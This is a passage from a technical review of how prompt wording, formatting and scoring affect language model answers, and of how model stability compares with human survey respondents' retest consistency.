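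The effects of prompt changes can compound. When the researchers applied two changes at once to Qwen3 8B, accuracy on MMLU fell by up to about 45 per cent, and the order of the changes affected the result. On HumanEval, a programming test, word-level changes reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The models had copied the broken words from the prompt into their programs, which failed to run even where the logic was sound.

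A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63 per cent of cases. This figure counts every reordering, however small, and several of the models had similar scores to begin with. The rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, falls from 1 to 0.94 when two neighbours in a list of six swap places. Spaces around punctuation lowered it to 0.91 on average, while line breaks around the prompt lowered it to 0.63, so models moved well beyond neighbouring places.

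### Why one run gives an upper bound

To find out how much of the variation comes from the prompt, Romanou and colleagues scored each answer as 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then applied the law of total variance, with questions in place of people:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_{iv}) = \operatorname{Var}_i\bigl(\bar{Y}_i\bigr) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{Var}_v(Y_{iv}).$$

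Here $Y_{iv}$ is the score on question $i$ in version $v$ of the prompt, $\bar{Y}_i$ is that question's average over all versions, and $N$ is the number of questions. The first term on the right measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the second measures how much correctness varies between versions of the same question. The second term made up roughly half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

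Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. If half of that, 0.08, is variance between versions of the same question, the chance that two versions give different results, one right and one wrong, is twice 0.08, or 16 per cent.

But each version ran only once, so the second term also contains any variation between runs. If a model has a 70 per cent chance of answering a question correctly in every version, the wording has no effect. Fifteen versions with one run each would still produce about ten or eleven right answers and four or five wrong ones. The calculation would count all of that variance, about 0.21, as an effect of the prompt. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) gives the general rule that an average over $n$ runs still contains the run-to-run variance divided by $n$. Ten runs of each version would cut the spurious 0.21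 to 0.021.

Romanou and colleagues therefore call their prompt share an upper bound. They assume the true share is only slightly lower because decoding was approximately deterministic. That assumption is reasonable for greedy decoding on one machine but less certain for models run on a company's servers.

### Twenty rewordings of one problem

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, made more elaborate changes with a system called BenchDrift. One language model rewrites each problem, sometimes in dozens of ways, for example as a story, as a program or as if for a farmer. A second discards rewordings whose answer has changed, and about 20 per problem passed this check on average. A third judges the replies leniently, accepting "a dozen" for "12", for example. They tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three tests, and the eight models answered each rewording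 at temperature zero.

Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved 93.4 per cent of the school mathematics problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2 per cent in at least one wording, but only 38.2 per cent in every wording. The gap between these last two measures averaged 74.7 percentage points across all models and tests.

Both extremes, however, depend on the number of rewordings. A model with an independent 95 per cent chance of solving each of 20 versions would solve all 20 only 36 per cent of the time. The worst case is useful to someone who needs every version to work, but it does not measure the accuracy that an unlucky user would get.

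Thakur and colleagues also report that weak models gain more from rewording than they lose, while strong models lose more than they gain. Much of this is because a model that already solves 94.8 per cent of the problems can gain at most 5.2 percentage points, so the result doesn't show that better models understand less robustly.

Adding extra whitespace to a problem made 11.7 per cent of previously correct answers wrong, while turning it into a series of smaller questions made 48.9 per cent wrong. The most damaging kinds of rewording were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77, so the failures are not just random. They also aren't confined to near-ties between possible outputs, since rewording made 18.5 per cent of correct answers wrong even when the model had given its original tokens an average probability of at least 95 per cent.

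Some of the rewordings may have changed the problem's meaning. In the paper's opening example, the original problem gives the thicknesses of some books and asks for the total. The paper shows a shortened version of the rewording that Phi-4 failed, which is a series of questions with no thicknesses. Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which was correct if the full version also omits the thicknesses. Language models did the rewording and the judging, and no people checked either. Using different models for those jobs cut the average share of problems lost from 45.9 to as little as 34.0 per cent.

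### How similar prompts move apart inside a model

A model computes the list of numbers $h$ in stages called layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, used this to explain why prompts with the same meaning can get different answers. They treat the model as a smooth function of $h$ and approximate it near one prompt by a straight line, which mathematicians call a first-order Taylor expansion. If $\Delta h$ is the difference between the lists for two prompts, the log-probability of the right answer $y$ changes by at most about

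$$|\Delta \log p(y)| \lesssim \lVert \nabla_h \log p(y) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert.$$

The first factor is how steeply the log-probability changes as $h$ changes, and the second is the distance between the two prompts inside the model. If the steepness is 0.1 and the distance is 2, the log-probability can change by about 0.2, which multiplies or divides the probability by about 1.2. Two prompts are sure to get nearly the same probability only if the product of the two factors is small.

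Liu and Chu found that the product grew instead. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning rose from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The steepness fell, but not by enough to stop the product from growing. By contrast, an image-recognition network they trained brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models do not group prompts by meaning in this way, and so have to learn each phrasing separately.

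The account fits one pattern in Brittlebench well. Typing errors produced the largest distances, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases. A typing error can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, whereas a paraphrase that replaces a few words leaves most tokens unchanged.

This explanation is incomplete, though. A high upper bound allows a large change in the answer but doesn't cause one, and a straight-line approximation becomes unreliable over long distances. The comparison with the image network is also uneven. Liu and Chu scaled that network's lists to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2, but they can't have done the same for the language model, where one distance was 70. Some of the growth may come from larger numbers in later layers. Forcing the two lists to be identical at a chosen layer did reduce the sensitivity, but that result would be expected under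 almost any explanation.

They also found that the prompt template usually influenced the right answer's raw score more than the question did. A template can change raw scores a lot without affecting the answer, because adding the same number, such as 5, to every token's score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. All eleven models had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

### Do larger models outgrow it?

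Increasing model size alone did not make answers more stable in several studies. Sadrieh cites results for the Llama 2 chat models in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter version to 15.6 for the 70-billion version. Su and colleagues found that on a common-sense test, the gap between separators was 29.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 40 for the 70B version.

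Romanou and colleagues likewise argue that their results challenge the idea that scale solves brittleness, but their figures support this mainly for word-level changes. Those changes still lowered the largest models' accuracy by 6 to 9 points, compared with about 9 for the smallest. Averaged over all four groups of changes, accuracy fell by 11.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B but 5.7 for the 70B version, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest fall, at 2.6. The Qwen models improved less regularly, with a fall of 4.6 points at 4 billion parameters, 6.6 at 8 billion and 3.6 at 32 billion. Most of the improvement with scale was on prompts with padding or added context.

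Letting a model reason before it answers helps only a little. Three word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.79 points without written-out reasoning and 2.38 points with it. The altered prompts also made the reasoning worse, according to a GPT-5 judge.

The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with its reasoning turned down. Developers have since released several more generations of models, many of which always reason at length. The older results are therefore weak evidence about how sensitive today's best models are to such changes, though they are good evidence that making a model larger doesn't by itself solve the problem.

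### Does rigid scoring create it?

A model can give a correct answer and still get no credit because the answer is in an unexpected form. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported brittleness arises this way. They gave seven models questions from six tests, each with 12 prompt templates, and scored the open models' multiple-choice answers in two ways. The traditional method ignores the model's reply and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted options. In the alternative, another language model reads the question, the correct answer and the reply, and judges whether the reply means the same as the correct answer.

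On the ARC science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25 to 90 per cent under the traditional method, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The average rank correlation between the orderings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. Some of this stability could come from a lenient judge accepting doubtful answers, but an automatic scorer for mathematics problems that recognises equivalent formulas gave rankings almost as stable as the judge's.

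Brittlebench shows signs of the same problem. Its scoring software reads only the option that the model puts inside an answer tag. With worked examples and quotation marks around the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 10.7 per cent, although guessing among four or five options would give roughly 20 to 25. A score that far below chance suggests that many replies contained no readable answer. Claude's accuracy without reasoning on unaltered questions was 79 per cent in the main results, but 92 per cent in the experiment on written-out reasoning, where the researchers excluded questions if they could not extract an answer. The two figures may weight the tests differently, but unreadable replies probably account for part of the gap.

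Even with better scoring, however, individual answers still change with the prompt. Hua and colleagues had people check the replies to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. For 27 per cent of the questions, some replies were right and others wrong. On the difficult GPQA questions, the figure was 48 per cent. Thakur and colleagues also used a lenient judge and still found many changes.

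An average can stay steady while individual answers change because the changes cancel out. Sadrieh measured this by comparing two gaps: the one between the best and worst templates for each question, averaged over questions, and the one between the best and worst templates for the whole test. If the same template were always best and the same one always worst, the two would be equal. In the models that Sadrieh trained, the gap for the whole test was on average 54 per cent smaller. (Purely random changes would also make it smaller, so not all of the difference is a reaction to particular wordings.)

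Hua and colleagues are therefore largely right about average scores, but critics who call the models brittle are right about single answers. Single answers matter to anyone who compares a model's answers with people's, question by question. For that purpose, scoring by correctness may even understate the instability, because it counts a model as stable when it switches from one wrong option to another. On a question of opinion, such a switch would mean the model had given a different opinion.

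### Half the variance or 3 per cent

Brittlebench attributes up to half of the variance to prompts, while Messing attributes 2.7 per cent of the variance on MMLU to prompts. The two analyses differ in almost every important respect.

| | Brittlebench | Messing's MMLU analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 15, including typing errors and padding | 4 wordings with the same answer format |
| Models | 8, including small open ones | 3, with an average accuracy of about 85% |
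| Runs of each prompt | 1 | 8 |
| Unreadable answers | No credit without the answer tag | Excluded the prompt that caused many of them |
| Variance analysed | Single answers | Average score |

The last row alone could explain much of the difference. For example, a commercial model in Brittlebench with a total variance of 0.16, a quarter of it due to the prompt, has a variance of 0.04 between versions of the same question and 0.12 between questions. If the effects of wording cancel out across questions, averaging over 200 questions with four wordings each shrinks the variance between questions to 0.12/200, or 0.0006, and the variance between versions to 0.04/800, or 0.00005. The prompt's share falls from 25 per cent to about 8, although the model's answers are the same. A share of 50 per cent would fall to 20.

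Milder changes and repeated runs could plausibly account for the rest. Scoring matters at least as much, since including the prompt that Messing excluded could have raised the 2.7 per cent to 70. The figure of 3 per cent applies to a capable model's average score under careful rewordings, and the figure of half applies to single answers under harsher changes to the prompt, so neither describes language models in general.

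### Averaging and training

The easiest remedies make the prompt more explicit. When Su and colleagues told Qwen2.5 7B which character separated the examples, its MMLU score rose by 14.2 points. Where the prompt can't name the separator, they recommend using a line break or an exclamation mark as the separator.

Calibration corrects a model's bias toward certain answers after the model has produced its probabilities. In one version that Sadrieh describes, the researcher replaces the question with something empty, such as "N/A", and records which answers the model still gives higher probability. This bias can only come from the rest of the prompt, so the researcher adjusts the probabilities to cancel it. A similar method for multiple-choice questions shuffles the options on a few examples to estimate the model's bias toward particular letters.

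Averaging means asking the question in several wordings and combining the answers. This reduces the influence of any one wording, but it multiplies the computation needed, and the result still depends on which wordings the researcher chose. None of these methods changes the model, so its answers are still brittle without them.

Training on many phrasings is meant to make the change permanent. Sadrieh compared several ways of doing this on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using 48 sets of training data and 11 unfamiliar test sets. The simplest method, which shuffles all the phrasings together, gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models but did not reliably make answers more consistent. Another method penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a model's outputs for different phrasings. It worked best on Llama 3.1 8B but did badly on both Qwen models, apparently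 because the consistency it enforced in training did not carry over to new tasks.

Sadrieh's own methods address a conflict between phrasings. During training, each phrasing implies a small adjustment, up or down, to each of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, at least two phrasings implied opposite adjustments to 57 per cent of them, and averaging the adjustments cancelled about a fifth of their size. One of the new methods, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest adjustments. For each parameter, it then finds whether the upward or downward adjustments are larger in total, and averages only those. A variant drops adjustments at random.

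On the two small models, these methods roughly halved the variance between phrasings of the same question. They had no advantage on the two 8-billion-parameter models, for which Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters. Large differences between the best and worst templates remained across all methods and models.

Greater consistency also doesn't guarantee better answers. Sadrieh examined six questions that a small Llama model answered especially inconsistently after ordinary training. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way however they were phrased, but one of those four answers was wrong.

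## Experiments that give people and models the same test

Reversing a list of labels can change a model's answer, but this is a difference between models and people only if people give the same answer in either order. Most experiments on prompts test only models, so researchers have to assume which changes a person would ignore. A few studies have tested people too, either by giving people and models the same altered wording or by asking both the same question twice.

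### The same altered instructions for both

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They wrote a base prompt for each of four labelling tasks: rating how offensive a text is, rating how polite it is, deciding whether a reply is ironic, and naming the emotion in a text. They then altered each one in about 40 ways. They expected people to ignore some changes, which they called neutral, and to react to others, which they called sensitive.

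| Category | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Order of the labels | Starting from "very offensive" instead of "not offensive at all" |
| Neutral | Synonyms | "Evaluate" or "judge" instead of "rate" |
| Neutral | Typing errors | "Offensiv" in every label |
| Neutral | Capitals and punctuation | Labels in capitals, or semicolons between them |
| Sensitive | Different labels | A scale from 1 to 7, or labels from "mild" to "extreme" |
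| Sensitive | Definitions | An explanation of what each label means |
| Sensitive | Extra requests | A confidence score or a justification |
| Sensitive | Emotional wording | "Please be careful with your rating" |

Many of the changes that affect answers add information or replace the options, so a different answer is not necessarily a sign of brittleness. For example, "moderately offensive" has no exact equivalent on a seven-point scale.

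Five open models from Meta, Mistral and the Falcon family, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, labelled 9,329 texts. Each model answered every combination of text and prompt 100 times, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. Sensitive changes to the prompt generally affected the answers more than neutral ones, and new labels affected them most. But reordering the labels had a large effect for a neutral change, and emotional wording had a small effect for a sensitive one. Llama 3.3 70B gave the most consistent answers on all four tasks.

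The human study covered only offensiveness and emotion, using ten prompts per task and about a tenth of the original texts. Ten people labelled each text under each prompt. Li and colleagues recruited all participants from the United States through the research site Prolific. Each person saw only one version of a task's prompt and labelled 20 texts, plus two more as attention checks.

Li and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far each altered prompt moved people's and models' answers from the answers to the base prompt. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so the shift was similar across prompts for people but depended heavily on the alteration for models. They attribute people's higher average to having fewer answers from people, and take the difference in spread as a sign that people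 are less brittle.

### Ten answers against a hundred

Comparing these scores with what chance would produce requires knowing whether they are divergences or the square roots of divergences, which some software returns instead. Li and colleagues call them divergences, but their own significance tests suggest they are square roots. For each altered prompt, they summed a chi-squared statistic, which measures the difference between two sets of counts, over all the texts. With ten answers in each set, a text's divergence in nats must be between 1/40 and about 1/29 of its chi-squared statistic.

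The reported scores are almost certainly square roots of divergences. The nine totals for offensiveness average 590. If a tenth of the original texts is about 150, the average statistic per text is 3.9, which implies an average divergence of 0.10 to 0.14 nats. The square roots of those figures are 0.31 and 0.37, close to the reported 0.32. If 0.32 were the divergence itself, the totals would have to average at least 960 if it was in bits, or nearly 1,400 if it was in nats, but the largest was 704.

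By the small-sample formula, two sets of ten answers from the same distribution over five equally likely labels have an average divergence of about 0.10 nats, or 0.32 after taking the square root. People's average score is therefore about what Li and colleagues would have found if the instructions had made no difference. With a hundred answers in each set, the formula gives 0.01 nats, or 0.10 after taking the square root, so most of the models' 0.22 reflects real changes.

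Squaring the scores to undo the square root gives a rough estimate of the size of the real effects. The models' average divergence was at least 0.07 nats, because the mean of the squared scores is $0.22^2 + 0.14^2$, and at most about 0.01 of that is sampling noise. For people, the four changes with no significant effect on offensiveness ratings had an average chi-squared total of 534, compared with 590 for all nine, which suggests that the instructions caused about a tenth of people's divergence, or 0.01 nats. On this estimate, the models were several times as brittle as the people, even though their reported average was lower.

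Li and colleagues' conclusion about average brittleness is probably right, but the two standard deviations are poor evidence for it, because a high noise floor compresses the differences between prompts. Suppose a change in wording adds 0.05 nats to the divergence in both groups. Because the score is the square root of the divergence, people's score rises from 0.32 to 0.39, while the models' score rises twice as much, from 0.10 to 0.24.

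The choice of prompts probably widened the models' spread too. Li and colleagues picked six of the nine altered prompts for each task because they had caused the largest, middling or smallest changes in the models' answers, but none for having extreme effects on people. It would be fairer to choose the prompts without looking at either group's answers, and to recalculate the scores from ten of each model's hundred answers, drawn at random.

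People may also have read the instructions less often than the models did. A model processes the instructions with every text, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have ignored them once they knew the task, despite being encouraged to read them each time. This could explain some of people's apparent robustness to misspelt instructions.

### Typing errors and reversed labels

Li and colleagues report in their abstract that typing errors and reversed labels affected people less than models. Their chi-squared tests show that people were not immune to either. The table gives the total for each change, with those that were significant at the 5 per cent level in bold. (Totals from different tasks are not comparable, because the numbers of texts and labels differ.)

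| Change from the base prompt, human answers | Offensiveness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Labels reversed (offensiveness) or shuffled (emotion) | **607** | 361 |
| "And" instead of "or" before the last label | 563 | 425 |
| Misspelt labels | 511 | **470** |
| Labels in capitals | 529 | 405 |
| New labels in words | **621** | **767** |
| Scale from 1 to 7 | **704** | not tested |
| Definitions | **632** | 373 |
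| Request for a confidence score | **612** | 390 |
| Request for a justification | not tested | 427 |
| Request to be careful | 531 | **465** |

People changed their answers in response to one of the two misspelt versions and one of the two reordered lists. The misspellings were much worse in the emotion task, where 12 of the 13 labels had errors and "pride" had become a different word, "pried". The only error in the offensiveness task was the missing "e" in "offensiv". People may well ignore typing errors up to a point and then start to misread the options. The experiment tested reversal only on the offensiveness scale, and it changed people's answers there, so the claim that people are resilient to reversal is true only in comparison with the models.

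These tests are approximate. With 18 tests at the 5 per cent level, about one would be significant by chance, and the result for reversed labels is among the weaker ones. The tests also treat all answers as independent, although each person labelled 20 texts. A group that happens to contain several harsh raters would give higher ratings on all 20, so chance differences between groups look more significant than they are. The evidence is strongest for the new labels, which had the largest totals in both tasks.

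New labels also shifted the models' answers more than most other changes did, and the changes that affected people generally affected models too. The exception was the request to be careful, which shifted people's emotion labels significantly but had little effect on models. People may slow down when they read that request, but these models answered with only a label, so they had no written reasoning to extend.

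Li and colleagues also found that people's and models' answers were more alike when both saw the same prompt. Part of this is automatic, because a model using a seven-point scale can hardly match people using five labels. The result for definitions is more informative, because the five labels stayed the same, yet models matched people better when both had read the definitions. Giving a model the annotators' exact instructions is therefore worthwhile, though it would help under either view of the models' variation.

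### Known human biases

If prompt brittleness mirrored human sensitivity to wording, models would react to the changes that sway people and ignore the ones people ignore. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested this with questions from the American Trends Panel, a survey by the Pew Research Center. They altered the questions in ways that produce five known biases:

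- **Acquiescence:** the altered question invited agreement by beginning "Wouldn't you agree that" and offering only yes or no.
- **Allow and forbid:** people may answer differently when asked whether something should be "forbidden" and when asked whether it should be "not allowed".
- **Response order:** in written surveys, people favour options near the top of the list.
- **Opinion floating:** when a survey adds "don't know" to a scale with a middle option, some people without a view move from the middle option to the new one.
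- **Odd and even scales:** when a survey removes the middle option, people who would have chosen it move to the mild options on either side.

For comparison, the researchers garbled the same questions in three ways that they expected people to read without difficulty. One method changed occasional letters, another swapped two letters inside each longer word, and the third scrambled every letter except the first and last. They used 739 pairs of questions for the biases and 1,839 for the garbled text.

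Nine models answered each version 50 times at temperature 1. Six were Llama 2 models, in three sizes with and without chat training. The others were Solar, a variant of the largest Llama 2 model, and two versions of GPT-3.5. For each pair, the researchers counted how many answers moved towards the options that the bias favours. They then tested whether the average over all pairs differed from zero.

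No model matched the human pattern on all five biases, and every model's answers shifted significantly on some of the garbled questions. The test averaged these shifts, so opposite shifts would cancel out, and the garbled words must have pushed the answers in a consistent direction. The largest Llama 2 model without chat training came closest to the human pattern, but garbling still significantly shifted its answers to the questions for three of the five biases. Larger models were not consistently more human-like.

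Preference training made the models less like people in two ways. The Llama 2 chat models were generally less sensitive than the untuned versions to the changes that sway people, especially leading questions and the choice between "allow" and "forbid". They were also more sensitive to garbled text. Garbling had a significant effect on both the chat model and its untuned counterpart in 29 settings. The effect on the chat model was larger in 23 of them. On average it was 81 per cent larger.

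Earlier research had found that people who are confident in their opinions are less swayed by wording. To test whether models show the same pattern, Tjuatja and colleagues measured the spread of each model's answers to the original question as entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, and compared it with how far the answers shifted when the question was changed. They found no link in seven of the nine models. The other two, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 turbo instruct, showed weak positive correlations, between 0.2 and 0.5.

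The missing link counts against treating entropy as a measure of human-like indecision. If a model were split on a question in the way an ambivalent person is, a leading question should sway it more easily. Chance should even have produced a slight link, because 50 answers to an evenly divided question vary more from one sample to the next than 50 answers to a lopsided one. (That applies only if the researchers ignored the direction of each shift. If they kept it, shifts in opposite directions could have hidden a link.)

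The experiment's main weakness is that it included no people. Tjuatja and colleagues relied on earlier survey research for the human biases and on word-recognition research for the claim that people can cope with scrambled letters. They compared only the direction of the effects, not their size. Li and colleagues' results with misspelt emotion labels suggest that people may be less robust to garbling than that claim implies. Tjuatja and colleagues also mention a similar assumption that failed. Webson and Pavlick had found that models did surprisingly well with irrelevant or misleading instructions and assumed that people would not, but they later tested people and found the assumption was wrong. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) has a safer design, which also gives people the reworded questionnaires and uses their consistency as the standard for judging the models.

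### Tests on newer models

Later studies have repeated parts of this experiment on newer models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on nine tasks in English, German and Polish. It used 37,975 variations of the questions, with wordings such as "do you agree" and "don't you agree". In English the models leaned towards "no", the opposite of the human tendency. These were classification tasks, many of them on legal texts, so they don't show how the models would answer questions of opinion.

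*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some recent models strongly favour "yes" and others strongly favour "no". Extreme biases persist in models that reason before answering. Since the direction varies between models, the bias probably comes from how each company trains its models rather than from a habit they all learned from human text.

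There is less evidence on the effect of answer order. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the options moved the average answer to survey questions by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or almost a whole point on a five-point scale. The base model was Phi-3-mini, which has fewer than 4 billion parameters, and the researchers suggest that its small size may explain why the effect was so strong. They compensated for the effect by reversing the options in half of the runs.

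A model can also react too little. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) gave people and four models the same scenarios to rate, with changes in wording that altered the meaning. People's ratings shifted by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 1.18 for Llama 3.1. CENTAUR, a version of Llama with further training, shifted by 1.25, so the extra training barely changed the result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also differed in which scenarios they reacted to.

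Together with Tjuatja and colleagues' results for chat models, this suggests that a single scale from brittle to robust is too simple. A model can be more sensitive than a person to changes in spelling but less sensitive to changes in meaning, and averaging over both kinds of change could make the model and the person look alike. A good test has to include changes that should affect the answer as well as changes that shouldn't. Even the newest of these comparisons with people used models that are now at least two generations old.

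### Asking the same question twice

Researchers can also repeat a question without changing its wording. For people, the usual measure of stability is the retest correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else. This requires individuals who can be tested more than once. Repeated runs of one prompt don't provide them, so researchers have to treat each model, or each simulated person, as an individual.

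For *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 50 models to 45 psychological questionnaires at the default temperature of 1. Three items, all from anxiety questionnaires, happened to appear twice with identical prompts. That gave 150 pairs of answers, of which 139 were usable. The two answers were the same in 70.5 per cent of the usable pairs, and their correlation was 0.55.

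People's answers to single items are about as stable. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.61 between the answers that 2,058 people gave to the same 49 items on two occasions about four weeks apart. The calculation first subtracts each item's average, so items on which nearly everyone agrees don't inflate the result.

Averaging many items makes both people and models look much steadier, because random changes in single answers partly cancel out. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, had 60 people in China complete personality questionnaires twice, two weeks apart. Their scores for whole traits correlated at 0.72 to 0.93 across the two sessions. In Plisiecki and colleagues' archive, 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same answer scale. The models' averages over those items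 correlated at 0.92 between the two questionnaires.

| Retest correlation | Single items | Averages of many items |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.61 (49 items, about four weeks apart) | 0.72 to 0.93 (personality traits, two weeks apart) |
| 50 language models | 0.55 (3 items, separate runs) | 0.92 (35 items, different questionnaires) |

The close match between the figures is weak evidence that models vary as people do. With only 139 pairs from three items, the models' 0.55 could easily have been 0.45 or 0.65. Lowering the temperature would also raise the correlation, because most models would repeat themselves more often, but it wouldn't make any model more like a person. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), some models gave exactly the same output 40 times in a row, for a correlation of 1, while others had a retest correlation of 0.93.

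The causes of the changes also differ. Repeated runs of a model differ because of sampling and numerical noise, whereas a person surveyed four weeks later may have read the news or changed their mind. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) lists the absence of stable respondent traits among the problems with language models that classical theories of psychological testing do not address. A similar correlation can therefore have different causes, because it measures only how large the unstable part is relative to the differences between individuals.

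### Are models less stable than people?

Wang and colleagues concluded that language models' answers are less stable than people's. They ran the same questionnaires 100 times on each of four models: ChatGLM3-6B, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Across all versions of the Big Five questionnaire, which measures five personality traits, the variance of a model's trait scores ranged from 0.97 to 14.62. By contrast, they write, the variance for individual people "approached zero".

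Nothing in the human data supports that statement. Wang and colleagues calculated correlations for people and variances for models, and a high correlation is compatible with a good deal of change in each person. If $r$ is the retest correlation and $S^2$ is the variance of scores across people on one occasion, the average variance within a person is about

$$(1 - r)\,S^2.$$

Each trait score is the sum of 12 answers from 1 to 5, so it can range from 12 to 60. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, which is plausible for such a scale, the variance within a person would be about 15 for agreeableness, where $r$ was 0.76. The models' variances were 1.7 for DeepSeek, 2.2 for GPT-4o, 8.7 for ChatGLM and 9.3 for Llama, so all four would be steadier than the average person on this trait.

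The published means and variances are also enough to calculate a retest correlation for the models, treating each of the four as an individual. This correlation is the variance between the models' means divided by the total variance.

| Trait, original Big Five questionnaire | People | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.84 | 0.96 |
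| Neuroticism | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Openness | 0.86 | 0.87 |

On the same statistic, the models were less stable than people on one trait and at least as stable on the other four, so the data do not support the claim that models are generally less stable than people. However, four models are far too few for a precise estimate, and large differences between these four raise the correlation. For example, DeepSeek and GPT-4o scored about 57 on agreeableness, while the two small models scored about 40.

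The human figures are not unusual. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for the same personality questionnaire. Such scores also don't capture some of the models' variation well. ChatGLM sometimes refused to answer, which lowered its scores, and Llama sometimes chose option C when there were only two options.

### Simulated people and their retests

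For survey research, the more relevant individuals are simulated respondents, which a model plays from a description in the prompt. *Plausible but Not Valid* had each of 31 models play the same 30 respondents 20 times, with a new random seed for every call. It reports the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between respondents. This ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a median of 0.87. The published figure for people was 0.78, and 23 of the 31 models matched or exceeded it.

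A model can easily give stable answers when the description of the respondent stays in the prompt. Even a model that relied on a crude stereotype of each respondent would repeat itself very reliably, so the result rules out sampling noise as a major problem but doesn't show that the answers are right. If the aim is to reproduce people, including their wavering, the simulations' correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.78 for real people, also suggests that most of the simulated people waver too little.

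The human correlation depends on the time between the two surveys. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol among other models, used one human benchmark with a ten-day gap and another with a two-year gap. Because some people will have changed their opinions in that time, the study treats the human correlation as a lower bound on how reliably people answer.

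The same study retested its simulated respondents with both identical and reworded questions. Rewording makes the test harder for a model because it also exposes prompt brittleness. It is also closer to retesting people, who often don't remember the exact wording of a question they answered two weeks earlier.

### A person's own consistency as the ceiling

A model that simulates a particular person can't reasonably be expected to predict every answer if that person changes a fifth of their answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, therefore judged their simulation of about 1,000 people against how consistently those people repeated their own answers. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for two hours, and the person then completed surveys and experiments. A language model used the interview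 to predict the person's answers. Two weeks later, the participants answered everything again.

In the best-known result, as *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) summarises it, the simulations matched participants' answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85 per cent as often as participants repeated their own answers. If participants repeated 80 per cent of their answers, for instance, the simulations would have matched 68 per cent, not 85, because 85 per cent of 80 is 68.

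A simulation can also match a person's answers more often than the person's own retest does, so the retest is not a true ceiling. Suppose someone would choose A on 80 per cent of occasions and B on the rest. Two of their own answers would agree 68 per cent of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), but a simulation that always predicts A would be right 80 per cent of the time, which is 118 per cent of the person's own consistency. This is possible because random variation affects both of the person's answers but need not affect the prediction.

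The same holds for correlations. *From Prompts to Constructs* gives the standard rule that a measure with a retest correlation of $r$ can correlate at most $\sqrt{r}$ with something measured perfectly. Single items had a retest correlation of 0.61, so their limit is 0.78. A simulation whose predictions correlated at 0.61 with people's answers would match the retest correlation but could still improve.

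Expressing a simulation's score as a percentage of the retest score can also overstate how well it predicts an individual. A simulation that gave the most popular answer to every question would match many people on many questions, and so score well above zero. *Item-Mean Surrogates* therefore subtracts each item's average before calculating a correlation, which then measures how well the simulation predicts the ways a person differs from the average.

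For some of the survey questions, Park and colleagues went beyond the ratio and used Spearman's correction. If $r_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed correlation between the simulations and the participants, and $r_{\text{human}}$ and $r_{\text{model}}$ are their retest correlations, the corrected value is

$$\frac{r_{\text{obs}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{human}}\, r_{\text{model}}}}.$$

With an observed correlation of 0.50 and retest correlations of 0.61 for people and 0.90 for the model, the corrected correlation is 0.67. The formula estimates how well the stable part of the simulation's answers matches the stable part of the person's. It treats changes between the simulation's runs, and changes in the person's answers over two weeks, as error. A simulation could therefore score perfectly even if its answers changed on entirely different questions from the person's.

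## Comparisons with the recorded answers of survey populations

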